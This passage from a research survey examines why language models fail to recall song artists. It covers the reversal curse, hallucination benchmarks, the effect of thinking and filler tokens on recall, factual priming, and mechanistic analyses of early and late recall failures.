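| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Directly recalled, out of those encoded | 63.3% | 84.6% |

Multiplying the two rows gives the share of facts that the model both stored and recalled directly, which is about 60% for rare facts and 84% for popular ones. Most of this difference comes from recall, as it does in the other frontier models. Thinking reduced Gemini-3-Pro's recall gap between rare and popular facts from about 21 points to 12.5. Small models such as Gemma3-4B had much larger gaps in encoding, so the older explanation still fits them.

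For songs, this would mean that a frontier model has often stored the artist of a minor single but can't name them when asked. The result may not hold for very obscure songs, because even the least-viewed pages are Wikipedia articles, and many B-sides have none. A model may have seen such a title a handful of times in track listings, or never, so we can't infer from the 94.5% encoding rate whether it has stored the artist.

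The researchers suggest that recall still depends on the contexts in which the model learned a fact. A hit turns up in reviews, interviews, charts and playlists, so a question about it will resemble something in the training data, while a B-side may appear in only one kind of context. But matching the exact wording doesn't seem to help. In 104 comparisons between questions that copied Wikipedia's phrasing and questions in everyday language, the researchers found no significant difference in overall success rates, though rewording could still help with one song and hurt with another. The long passage may help by supplying related facts rather than familiar phrases.

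### From title to artist and back

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and others reported that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to answer questions that go from B to A. They called this the reversal curse. For example, a model might name Stevie Wonder as the artist when given the title "Superstition", but fail to produce the title when given a description of his record.

Calderon and colleagues define the two directions by the order of information in the source text. An article about a song normally gives the title and then the artist, so "Who recorded 'Superstition'?" would be a direct question. A reverse question would be "Which song was the lead single from Stevie Wonder's *Talking Book*?" It needs the album or some other detail because "Which song did Stevie Wonder record?" has many correct answers. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the direct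 direction and 74% in the reverse direction. It could recall only about 65% both ways, so the requirement to answer all four questions explains part of the apparent recall problem. For a user who only wants to go from titles to artists, the direct figure is the relevant one. Thinking helped more with reverse questions and reduced GPT-5's gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2.

The order of artist and title in the training text is less clear than the order of names in most facts. Playlists and video titles often put the artist first, as uploaders mostly did in a collection of YouTube titles that Hachmeier and Jäschke annotated. For a hit, the training data probably contains both orders many times, so the reversal curse should matter less. If an obscure song appears only in track listings under the artist's name, a model might recall the title from the artist more easily than the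 artist from the title.

Lyrics have a fixed order, so they show the asymmetry more clearly. In *RECALL*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 about the US national anthem. It correctly gave the line that follows the one about the flag still being there, but when asked which line comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave", it kept giving a wrong line from earlier in the verse. Llama-3-405B, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same problem, even when told to work step by step. This is an example, not a measured failure rate, and newer models may do better.

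Nwadike and colleagues explain the difficulty with Bayes' rule. A model trained to predict the next token can easily estimate how probable line b is after line s. To find the line that comes before b, it would have to compute

a = arg max P(b | s) P(s)

over all possible lines s. P(s) is how common a line is in general, and "arg max" picks the line with the highest product. The model can evaluate any single candidate but can't try them all. Their solution is to ask first for the lines surrounding the one in question, and then ask the model to pick out the preceding line. Writing the verse from the beginning turns a backward question into a forward one, and the answer is then in the text. With GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, this worked for every one of about 50 famous texts, including "Jingle Bells" and other songs.

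They also trained a small transformer on invented pairs to see how much examples of reversal help. Each pair had a forward form, like "'Superstition', recorded by, Stevie Wonder", and an inverse form, like "Stevie Wonder, recorded, 'Superstition'". After training on all of the forward forms and half of the inverse forms, the model got none of the remaining inverse forms right, so it had not learned a general rule for reversing facts. When the training data also included the same sequences written backwards, it got all of them right.

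Repetition in ordinary text can also help a model recall a name that came earlier. Another small transformer learned sequences such as "79, 155, 264, 79", where the first number returns at the end. Given 264, it could continue with 79 and then 155, although 155 had come before 264 in training. A song title or artist's name that recurs throughout an article could provide the same kind of link. But when several different numbers had followed the repeated one in training, the model could only pick among them at random. "Stevie Wonder" precedes dozens of titles, so returning to his name wouldn't be enough to find a particular song.

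The results for multiple-choice questions may have a similar explanation. Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when models chose from four options, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. They conclude that models store the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in one. However, the options in a reverse question include the title. The model can go from "Superstition" to Stevie Wonder in the usual direction and check whether he matches the question, just as it can test a candidate line in Bayes' rule. Good scores on these questions therefore show that the model has stored enough to recognise the pair, but it may have no separate link from the artist to the title.

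Listing an artist's songs adds a difficulty because the question has several correct answers. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examines how models produce different correct answers to one question, and its test subjects include 2,077 recording artists. Llama-3-8B succeeded for 12.6% of the artists and Mistral-7B for 9.9%, compared with about 70% for both when naming cities in a country. These are small models, and according to the paper, obscure artists, outdated data and strict title matching may have lowered the scores. The scores also don't isolate the reversal curse, since a model can fail by repeating itself or by naming another artist's song after a correct start.

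### What researchers have measured on music

Few experiments test the recall of performers in particular. The most direct results come from Hachmeier and Jäschke, who asked models about the original performer and the songwriter of much-covered songs. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters answered both questions correctly for 49% of the title mentions in their YouTube data and failed completely for 7%. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 30% and 14%. The rest were partial passes. Because these are percentages of mentions, a song that appears in several videos seems to count more than once.

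We can't read a rate of correct title-artist pairs from these results, because the models date from 2024 and a model can fail a question about the songwriter even when it knows the singer. The results do show that stored facts about a song, such as who sang it, help a model recognise its title in text. When GPT-4o-mini had to pick out song titles in video titles, it found 85% of the mentions of songs whose test questions it had passed and 61% of the mentions of songs whose questions it had failed.

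*The Role of Large Language Models in Musicology* (2024) presents 400 multiple-choice questions that a language model generated from the *New Grove Dictionary* and people then checked. GPT-4o answered 59% of them correctly, and 60% of those about people. Guessing among four options would give 25%. The questions are more specialised than asking who sang a hit song, but the model only has to recognise the right answer.

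EntityQuestions, a dataset of simple questions about named entities, includes the template "Who performed [E]?", which is very close to the running example. The scores for individual templates in *Can a Frozen Pretrained Language Model be used for Zero-shot Neural Retrieval* (2023) measure how often a search system finds a document containing the answer, so they don't measure how often a model recalls the performer from memory. *ArtistMus* (2025) is also a benchmark for systems that use retrieved documents to answer questions about musicians.

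A good test of title-artist recall would adapt WikiProfile to songs. It would need hits and obscure tracks, questions from title to artist and from artist to title, separate scores for original recordings and covers, and some songs released after the training data ends to control for guessing.

### How often current models are wrong or decline to answer

WikiProfile's grades leave out refusals, which were rare because the prompts asked for short, direct answers. In everyday use it matters a great deal whether a model that can't recall an artist says so or invents one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, measures this with difficult questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The company, which compares AI models, publishes three scores. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate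 is

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. The net score runs from −100 to 100. It rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, while declining to answer costs nothing.

Models with high accuracy often don't have low hallucination rates. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the most accurate models were Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28%. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, Gemini 3 Pro Preview then reached 54% accuracy with a hallucination rate of 88%, which means it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time when it didn't give the right one.

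Artificial Analysis reported that the best accuracy had risen to 57% in April 2026, with GPT-5.5, and to 67% in September, with Claude Fable 5.1. Version 1.1 of the benchmark removed questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, but Claude Fable 5.1 still has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%.

The following approximate shares of all questions are calculated from the published figures, assuming the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The first two models were tested on the original version and the others on version 1.1.

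| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 40% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 33% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. A user who checks every name might prefer Claude, while someone who copies artists' names into a catalogue without checking them would be better off with Gemini. A low hallucination rate alone isn't a good reason to choose a model. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a tiny model that can hardly have stored much and must have declined almost every question it couldn't answer.

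None of the benchmark's subject areas is music, and its questions are deliberately hard, so a wrong-answer rate of 5% or 22% can't be applied to questions about hit songs. The leading entries also use a lot of thinking, so their scores don't show what the models can recall without it. The best evidence comparing recall with and without thinking still comes from WikiProfile, which tested older models. GPT-5 recalled 61.8% of the facts with thinking off, and 84.1% including those it recalled only with thinking. For Gemini-3-Pro, the share rose from 72.4% to 87.7%. The higher figures slightly overstate how well the models do with thinking on, because thinking sometimes makes a model miss a fact it would otherwise have recalled.

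## Why does thinking first help with a question that needs no reasoning?

Thinking first helps models name many facts that they have stored but can't recall directly, as the WikiProfile results showed. It helps even when the question is who recorded a song, which has no intermediate results to write down as a long multiplication does. The extra text might give the network more positions to compute with, whatever the words say. It might supply related facts that act as cues, or that the model uses to infer an artist it has never stored. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in *Thinking to Recall* that separate the first of these explanations from the other two.

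### The same models with thinking on and off

The researchers used Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which are hybrid models that can run with or without thinking. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so any difference in its scores comes from how it uses what it has stored.

The researchers took their questions from two datasets, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. SimpleQA-Verified is a corrected selection of 1,000 short factual questions from the benchmark SimpleQA. From EntityQuestions, they took 250 questions for each of four relations: the company that produces a product, the music label that represents an artist, the author of a work, and a person's spouse. They chose relations with many possible answers and a clear type of answer. The four don't include the template "Who performed [E]?", and the researchers combined the scores for all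 four, so we can't tell from the results how much thinking helps with questions about music.

For every question, the researchers sampled 100 answers in each mode and computed pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c out of n samples are correct, the usual estimate for one question is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n samples are all wrong. The score for a dataset is the average over its questions, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

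With a large k, the score shows whether a model can produce the answer at all. If "Stevie Wonder" has a 10% probability on each attempt, it is almost certain to appear within 100 attempts. If the probability is 0.1%, the chance that it appears within 100 attempts is only about 10%. So if thinking only helped with names that were already fairly likely, the scores with and without thinking would converge as k grew.

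Thinking raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, for all three models on both datasets. The scores with and without thinking didn't converge as k increased, and the gap often widened. Thinking nearly doubled the score in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. Without thinking, the models would therefore almost never produce some of the correct answers.

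To summarise each comparison in one number, Gekhman and colleagues define reasoning effectiveness as

Ω(N) = Σₖ k · (ONₖ − OFFₖ) / OFFₖ ÷ Σₖ k

where ONₖ and OFFₖ are the pass@k scores with and without thinking, and both sums run from k = 1 to N. This is the average relative improvement, with more weight on larger k. The paper uses N = 100, but a made-up case with four songs and two samples per song shows how the measure works.

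| | Correct without thinking | Correct with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Song A | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Song B | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Song C | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Song D | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Pass@1 rises from 3/8 to 4/8, an improvement of 33.3%. Pass@2 rises from 2/4 to 3/4, an improvement of 50%. The measure is then

Ω(2) = (1 × 33.3% + 2 × 50%) / 3 = 44.4%

In the real data, Ω was higher for less capable models, and higher on SimpleQA-Verified than on EntityQuestions. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that weaker models have more knowledge they can't reach directly. But the formula may explain part of this pattern, because it counts a rise from 10% to 20% as a 100% improvement and a rise from 50% to 60% as only a 20% improvement.

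The researchers also checked whether thinking helped by breaking questions into steps. If it did, the questions that SimpleQA-Verified labels as multi-step or requiring reasoning should have gained more than the others. They found no clear sign of this, and for Gemini-2.5-Pro it was uncertain whether the labelled questions gained at all. But there were few such questions, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

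### What "Let me think." can do

The remaining experiments used only Gemini-2.5-Flash. To test whether the content of the thinking matters, the researchers replaced it with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 0.262 with this text and 0.206 without any thinking. On EntityQuestions, it was 0.554 with the text and 0.457 without thinking.

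The model might perform better in thinking mode for another reason, for instance because it saw more training examples in that mode. As a control, the researchers left thinking mode on but inserted "Let me think." only once. The model did consistently better when the sentence was repeated, so the length of the text made a difference. One question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model correctly answered 2018 after its own thinking, which contained nothing useful, and after the repeated sentence. It got the year wrong without thinking and after a single "Let me think."

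With its own thinking, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% in a later analysis that left out a few questions. On a single attempt, then, meaningless text seems to provide most of the benefit. No length of meaningless text did as well as real thinking over the whole range of k. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew until the text was about 2,000 tokens long and then declined. The longest text was more than 16,000 tokens.

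Meaningless text can help because every extra token adds a position with its own residual stream. Attention can carry information about a song to these positions and from there to the answer, so the network can do more work in parallel. The extra positions don't allow a longer chain of steps, because each layer passes information only to higher layers and fixed text doesn't bring any results back to the first layer. When the model writes a result itself, such as the name of an album, that result enters the first layer as input and the network can use it in further steps.

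In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) examined what two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, do at such positions. Their questions combined recall with arithmetic, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. Adding dots or other meaningless tokens between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek's accuracy on these questions from 54% to about 72%. Placing them before the question didn't help.

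With the extra tokens, the answer position attended less to the question and more to those tokens, which in turn attended to the question. In problems that added two recalled numbers, the logit lens showed the first number at the early tokens, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. To test whether the model used this information, Brauer and colleagues took what attention reads at the filler positions for one question and inserted it while the model processed another question that added the same number to a different fact. The answer to the first question rose from about 96th place to 11th among the model's predictions for the second, and the model gave it as its answer in 13% of cases.

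This evidence is limited when applied to recalling artists' names, because the extra tokens may have helped DeepSeek more with addition than with recall. When it got the sum of two facts wrong, both facts were usually still readable, and only the sum was missing.

The benefit also varies widely. According to Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, models from before 2024 gained nothing from such text, while Claude Opus 4.5 went from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition maths problems. *Think Fast* (2026) reports practically no effect across its benchmarks, but a moderate improvement for GPT-5.4 and the Opus models when the question was repeated. Repetition has a particular advantage because every word in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. If the prompt "'Superstition' is a song by" is repeated, the vector at the second mention of the title could reflect that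 the sentence is about a performer.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found that the gains from filler depend on its type, the task and the model, and that some may come from changes in attention or position rather than extra computation. The control with a single "Let me think." doesn't exclude this, because longer text also moves the answer further from the question. Extra computation is still a plausible explanation for the Gemini-2.5-Flash results, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

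### Related facts as cues

Gekhman and colleagues read the model's thinking and found that it mostly listed candidates, recalled related facts or described how it would search for the answer. Logical derivations were rare. The researchers suspected that the related facts made the answer easier to retrieve, an effect they call factual priming and compare to spreading activation in human memory.

To test this, the researchers had a language model extract the facts from each piece of thinking and delete any that merely repeated the question. It then deleted every statement that gave away either the correct answer or the one the model had chosen, but kept facts that mentioned the answer in another context. The researchers gave Gemini-2.5-Flash the remaining facts either as extra context with thinking off or in place of its thinking with thinking on. As a control, they used meaningless sentences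 of similar length.

The facts did better than the meaningless sentences in both versions, and they recovered most of the gain in pass@k even with thinking off. On EntityQuestions, the list of facts did as well as the full thinking it replaced, although it was much shorter. When the researchers used a stricter filter that deleted every fact mentioning the answer in any way, the benefit shrank, but the facts still did considerably better than the meaningless sentences.

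When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. It also named Birendra with thinking off when the researchers gave it the list with only the first nine kings. When they gave it meaningless text instead, it named the seventh king. This is a clear case of going through intermediate steps, like reciting a verse to find the next line.

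An invented example shows how the same thing could work for a song. Suppose Nell Ardmore recorded "Salt on the Wire" for her album *Low Tide Radio*, with Tomas Reel on drums and Ida Finch on bass. All three used to play in a band called the Copper Weirs. (None of these people or records exist.) A model without thinking says that Ida Finch recorded the song. With thinking, it first writes:

- "Salt on the Wire" is on *Low Tide Radio*.
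- Tomas Reel and Ida Finch play on *Low Tide Radio*.
- Reel and Finch were members of the Copper Weirs.
- Nell Ardmore recorded "Salt on the Wire".

The filter deletes the last statement. If the model then answers "Nell Ardmore" with thinking off and the other three facts in its context, those facts helped it find her name.

They could do so by adding to her score. Suppose the question alone gives Ardmore a score of 2 and Finch a score of 3. If these were the only candidates, softmax would give Ardmore 27% and Finch 73%. If the album adds 0.8 to Ardmore's score and the band adds 0.7, her score reaches 3.5 and her probability rises to 62%. The album alone would have brought her to 45% and the band alone to 43%, so neither fact is enough by itself to put her ahead. These numbers are made up too, and in practice the facts could also raise Finch's score, since two of them mention her.

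But the model might also have reasoned that the Copper Weirs had three members, that two of them only play instruments on the album, and that the singer must be the third. It could do this without having stored who recorded "Salt on the Wire". The filter removes statements that give away the answer, but it can leave several facts that together imply it. So the experiment shows that the content of the thinking matters, but not whether it helps the model recall a stored answer or infer the answer from other facts.

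### False facts in the thinking

The cues a model generates for itself can be false. To find out how much this matters, Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash use web search to check every fact extracted from all 100 samples for each question. They left out samples that contained no facts, as well as samples with facts the search couldn't confirm or refute. They counted each remaining sample as clean if all its facts were true. The table shows how often the final answer was correct.

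| | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All facts true | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false fact | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Hard questions could explain much of this difference. A model that knows little about an obscure band will probably write more false facts about it and also get its songs wrong, even if the false facts don't influence the answer. The researchers therefore compared clean and false samples for the same question, using only questions that had at least ten samples of each kind and a mix of right and wrong answers. For each question, they plotted the success rate after false facts against the success rate after true ones, then fitted a line to the points. If false facts made no difference, the slope should be about 1. It was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

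This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a success rate based on ten or twenty samples is imprecise, and random error in the rates on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even if there is no real effect. The average difference within questions would be easier to interpret.

The checking may also be unreliable for obscure music. The researchers reviewed 20 of the verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them, but they had told the checking model to call a fact incorrect if it found no evidence for it. A true statement about a B-side with no web page could therefore count as false.

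Even a reliable difference within questions wouldn't show what caused it. In the invented example, the model might already have been likely to answer "Ida Finch", and this might have led it to write that she sang on *Low Tide Radio*. The false statement would then result from that tendency rather than cause the wrong answer. An experimenter could test this by inserting the false statement into otherwise accurate thinking and counting how often the answer changed.

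False facts in the thinking could still be a useful warning of a wrong answer, whether or not they cause it. Gekhman and colleagues calculated from existing samples that if Gemini-2.5-Flash answered only after thinking that contained some facts, its expected accuracy would rise from 27.9% to 30.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 58.4% on EntityQuestions. If all the facts also had to be true, it would reach 31.3% and 59.8%. A system with web search could usually look up the artist directly, so this might be more useful in training, where developers could reward thinking that contains true facts.

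### Longer thinking and training for recall

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 models on three sets of factual questions and found that most didn't become consistently more accurate as they thought for longer. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, wrote more than eight times as much with almost no change in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 improved by over six percentage points on SimpleQA when its thinking limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but partly because it often couldn't finish thinking within the lower limit. Raising the limit to 2,048 tokens brought no further improvement.

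Several models also gave more wrong answers when they thought for longer. For GPT-5 mini, the share of SimpleQA questions it got wrong rose by more than 15 percentage points as its thinking grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the rise was 25 points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer with less thinking. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors when it thought for longer, but in 93% of the cases where it avoided an error, it declined to answer rather than finding the right answer.

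In one example, gpt-oss-20b first wrote that somebody had "maybe" received an honour in 2005, added invented details, and ended up fairly sure of the year. Zhao and colleagues see this as confirmation bias. They also report that wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through the thinking at low effort and 17% at high effort. But if the high-effort thinking was eight times as long, the wrong answers appeared later there, after about three times as many tokens.

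These results are compatible with those of Gekhman and colleagues, who compared thinking with no thinking. Zhao and colleagues compared different amounts of thinking, and note that some can still be better than none. They also point out that a fixed model can't gain new information about an arbitrary fact by thinking longer, only make better use of what is in its weights. Once it has done that, further text gives it more chances to become confident in a wrong name.

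Better thinking might therefore be more useful than longer thinking. Developers mostly use maths and programming problems to train models to think, and this may not teach the models how to search their memory. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) first added the instruction "think step-by-step" to trivia questions. Four models that already think by default improved by 0.8 percentage points on average. Three of the four got slightly worse at maths with the same instruction.

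Ma and Hewitt then trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning. The model wrote its thinking and an answer, and the reward depended on whether the answer was correct, with a small penalty for the wrong format. They did not specify what the thinking should contain. A separate model picked out gpt-oss-20b's single final answer to each question, and the table gives the share that were correct.

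| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no thinking | 45.2% | 24.6% | not given |
| Original model, with thinking | 60.1% | 30.7% | 3.5% |
| Trained on its own successful thinking | 63.8% | 31.5% | 4.0% |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 70.0% | 34.9% | 4.1% |

The model was trained only on TriviaQA questions, so its improvement on Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches, suggests that it became better at recall in general. The small change on SimpleQA could be due to chance. When the model was trained just to output the correct answers, without any thinking of its own, it scored only about 26% on TriviaQA.

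The trained model's thinking was slightly longer but not visibly better. It often just named the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and then reasoned its way to an "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model wrote only that the answer was Rudyard Kipling. Ma and Hewitt point out that any text that helps the model recall the answer is good thinking for this purpose, even if it makes little sense to a reader. But the training may also have improved direct recall, in which case the model no longer needed to think before naming Kipling. Testing it with thinking off would help show whether this happened.

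Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, show that training can improve direct recall. They used a similar reward but allowed no thinking, and made sure no test question asked about a fact from the training questions. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters improved by about 27% on average relative to their starting scores. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B went from 30% to 46%. Prompting the untrained models to think step by step helped less, and not in every case. Training brought no real gain on SimpleQA, where the models rarely produced a right answer to reward.

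Much of the improvement came from names the models could already produce occasionally. After training, the models did as well in one or two attempts as they had in 16 or 32 before, but with 256 attempts the untrained models nearly caught up. Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking still gave a clear advantage at 100 attempts. The studies differ in their models, questions and numbers of attempts, so this is only a hint that thinking can help models recall names that are harder to bring out by training direct recall.

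### Retrieval, computation or inference?

Calderon and colleagues also consider the possibility that thinking just makes a model's answers more varied. If a model names the same wrong artist eight times out of eight, more varied answers might include the right one twice. This would increase the number of songs with at least one correct answer, but not the number that the model gets right nearly every time.

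To check this, Calderon and colleagues use the share of correct answers in eight attempts to calculate how likely the model would be to reach a given number of correct answers in another eight. A song passes if that probability is above 50%. With five correct answers, for example, the model would almost certainly name the right artist at least once in another eight attempts, so the song would pass the easy threshold. The model would have only about a 14% chance of naming the artist seven or more times, so the song would fail the strict threshold.

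Thinking helped at both easy and strict thresholds in the models trained to think, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, so greater variety can't be the whole explanation. In the Gemma3 models, which thought only because the prompt asked them to, it helped at easy thresholds and hurt at strict ones. Trained thinking may therefore improve recall in a way that prompted thinking doesn't, though the two groups of models also differ in size and other parts of their training.

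This leaves deliberate retrieval, extra automatic computation and inference. The table shows what each would predict if it were the only reason thinking helps a model name a song's artist.

| What the experimenter does | Deliberate retrieval | Extra automatic computation | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the thinking with meaningless text of the same length | The benefit disappears | The benefit remains | The benefit disappears |
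| Replaces the album in the thinking with another artist's album | The right name becomes less likely | Nothing changes | The model names the other artist |
| Asks about songs whose artist the model hasn't stored | No benefit | No benefit | A benefit, if the model knows enough about the album or the band |

The results with "Let me think." suggest that extra computation accounts for much of the benefit on a single attempt. It is less clear that this computation is automatic. Brauer and colleagues read intermediate numbers at the meaningless tokens, and a version of the J-lens found them in the same places as the logit lens. A model might similarly represent *Talking Book* while it processes "Let me think." and use it to find Stevie Wonder. This would be deliberate retrieval without writing the album's name, and the first test in the table would not detect it. To rule it out, an experimenter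 would have to remove such concepts at the filler positions and see whether the benefit remained.

The facts a model writes while thinking provide a further benefit, which must come from either deliberate retrieval or inference. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovers less than 20% of the facts a model hasn't stored, a much smaller share than for stored facts it can't recall directly. They take this as evidence for retrieval, since the facts require no complex deduction. This is good evidence, but a model that has stored a song's artist has usually also stored more about the album and the band, so it has more to infer from as well. Retrieval probably accounts for most of this benefit, with inference contributing in some cases.

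The second test can't settle this by itself, because a false album can override a stored fact. Songs from film soundtracks and compilations with many performers would be useful, since the album's name doesn't reveal the artist but may still help the model recall them. If true facts about a song's soundtrack help the model more than equally long facts about a different soundtrack, and none of these facts mention the performers, the true facts must be acting as cues for a stored title-artist pair.

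## At which stage does a wrong name arise?

Suppose someone asks a model who recorded "Superstition" and it answers "Marvin Gaye". The correct answer is Stevie Wonder, who, like Gaye, recorded for Motown. The model failed to produce the right name, and it gave a wrong one when it could have said that it didn't know. These two errors can have separate causes.

### Songs the model never stored

The model may never have stored the title-artist pair. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues mathematically that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. In one of its examples, three popular models answered a question about the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. A model can learn from true sentences that a musician's name tends to follow a song title, and then produce a name after a title whose artist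 it never stored.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small transformer on invented biographies. Each person had six attributes, such as a university and an employer. The model first learned how common each university or employer was. Its performance then stayed level while its attention heads learned to carry information from a person's name to the position of the answer. It learned facts about individuals only after that.

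To detect hallucinations, the researchers asked about people who were missing from the training data. The loss on a fact is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. A model that knows only how common each answer is can't get its average loss below

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the share of people with answer v. If there were 100 equally common recording artists, H would be log 100, or about 4.6. A model that instead gave 90% to one arbitrary artist and spread the rest evenly would have an average loss of about 6.8 on new songs. A loss above H therefore shows that the model is too confident in wrong answers.

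The model's loss on 16,000 unseen people rose above H at about the time it began to learn facts about the people in its training data. The model was still less confident about unseen people than about those it had learned. This suggests that when a model is asked who recorded a song, its answers should vary more between attempts if it hasn't stored the artist's name. But the biographies included no examples of admitting ignorance, so this model had no chance to learn to decline to answer.

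Teaching a finished model new facts can also damage its knowledge of old ones. When the researchers trained their model on new people, it lost much of its knowledge about the old people within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in the old biographies helped only partly. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a small MLP without any attention showed the same behaviour, so the damage was probably in the MLPs.

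Further training caused no such rapid loss when it covered people who had appeared only rarely in the model's earlier training data, and accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. Extra training might therefore help with an old B-side that appeared a few times in a model's training data. For a song released after the training data ends, giving the model a document about the song would be safer.

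### Early and late failures

Recall can fail at the song title, if the MLPs don't add the artist, or later, if attention heads select the wrong item. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for both failures in three older models, using about 80,000 unfinished sentences about general facts.

For each wrong answer, they applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject. If the right answer was among the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they counted the error as a late failure. Otherwise, they counted it as an early failure.

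| | Llama-2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Early failures, out of all errors | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Late failures, out of all errors | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The researchers then used causal tracing in reverse. They kept only noise that made the model prefer the right answer, then restored single activations from the original run, which had produced the wrong answer. Lower-layer MLP activations mattered most in early failures, and upper-layer attention activations in late ones.

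However, the top 1% of Llama-2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, which could include the names of many Motown singers, so a late failure doesn't prove that the model has stored the particular pair. The pair may also be stored despite an early failure, because the model might still complete a passage like those in WikiProfile.

A model's uncertainty doesn't reliably separate early failures from late ones. Yu and colleagues write that models are less certain of their answers in early failures, but the average entropy they report, a measure of uncertainty, was higher for late failures (4.76) than for early ones (4.54).

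They also trained the models to correct both failures by rewarding MLP outputs that favoured the right answer and attention outputs that favoured it over the wrong one. Llama-2 then correctly answered 47.6% of reworded versions of Natural Questions items it had previously got wrong, compared with 41.8% after ordinary training on the same answers. It also kept more of its earlier correct answers, 95.5% against 82.3%. But the method requires somebody to supply the right answers, so it repairs known errors and doesn't help with songs that nobody has checked.

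### Competing artists

A model can give a wrong name because that name is more strongly associated with the subject than the right one is. Yu and colleagues measured association by the inner product of the subject's and the answer's input vectors. In late failures, it averaged 1.69 for the wrong answer and 1.17 for the right one. In early failures, the averages were lower, at 0.81 and 0.47. Late failures were easier to correct: 55% of the noise samples made the model rank the right answer above the wrong one, compared with 14% for early failures.

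A model might answer "Marvin Gaye" because his name often appears in texts about Motown. If so, it will probably give his name for other, less familiar Motown songs too. If it answers "Jeff Beck", the association may come from the cover he recorded with his trio. In that case, adding "1972" to the question should make Wonder a more likely answer.

Songs that share a title are harder to identify. A model asked about an obscure song called "Thriller" receives the same tokens as it would for Michael Jackson's, so without an album, a year or some other detail, it can't tell which song the user means. Yu and colleagues used only questions with a single correct answer, so their results don't show how often covers or shared titles cause errors.

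### How a model registers that a title is familiar

A strong competitor explains why the model prefers Gaye to Wonder, but not why it gives a name at all. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs inside Google's Gemma 2 models that a name is familiar, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. For an activation x, it computes

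a(x) = JumpReLU(xW_enc + b_enc)

SAE(x) = a(x)W_dec + b_dec

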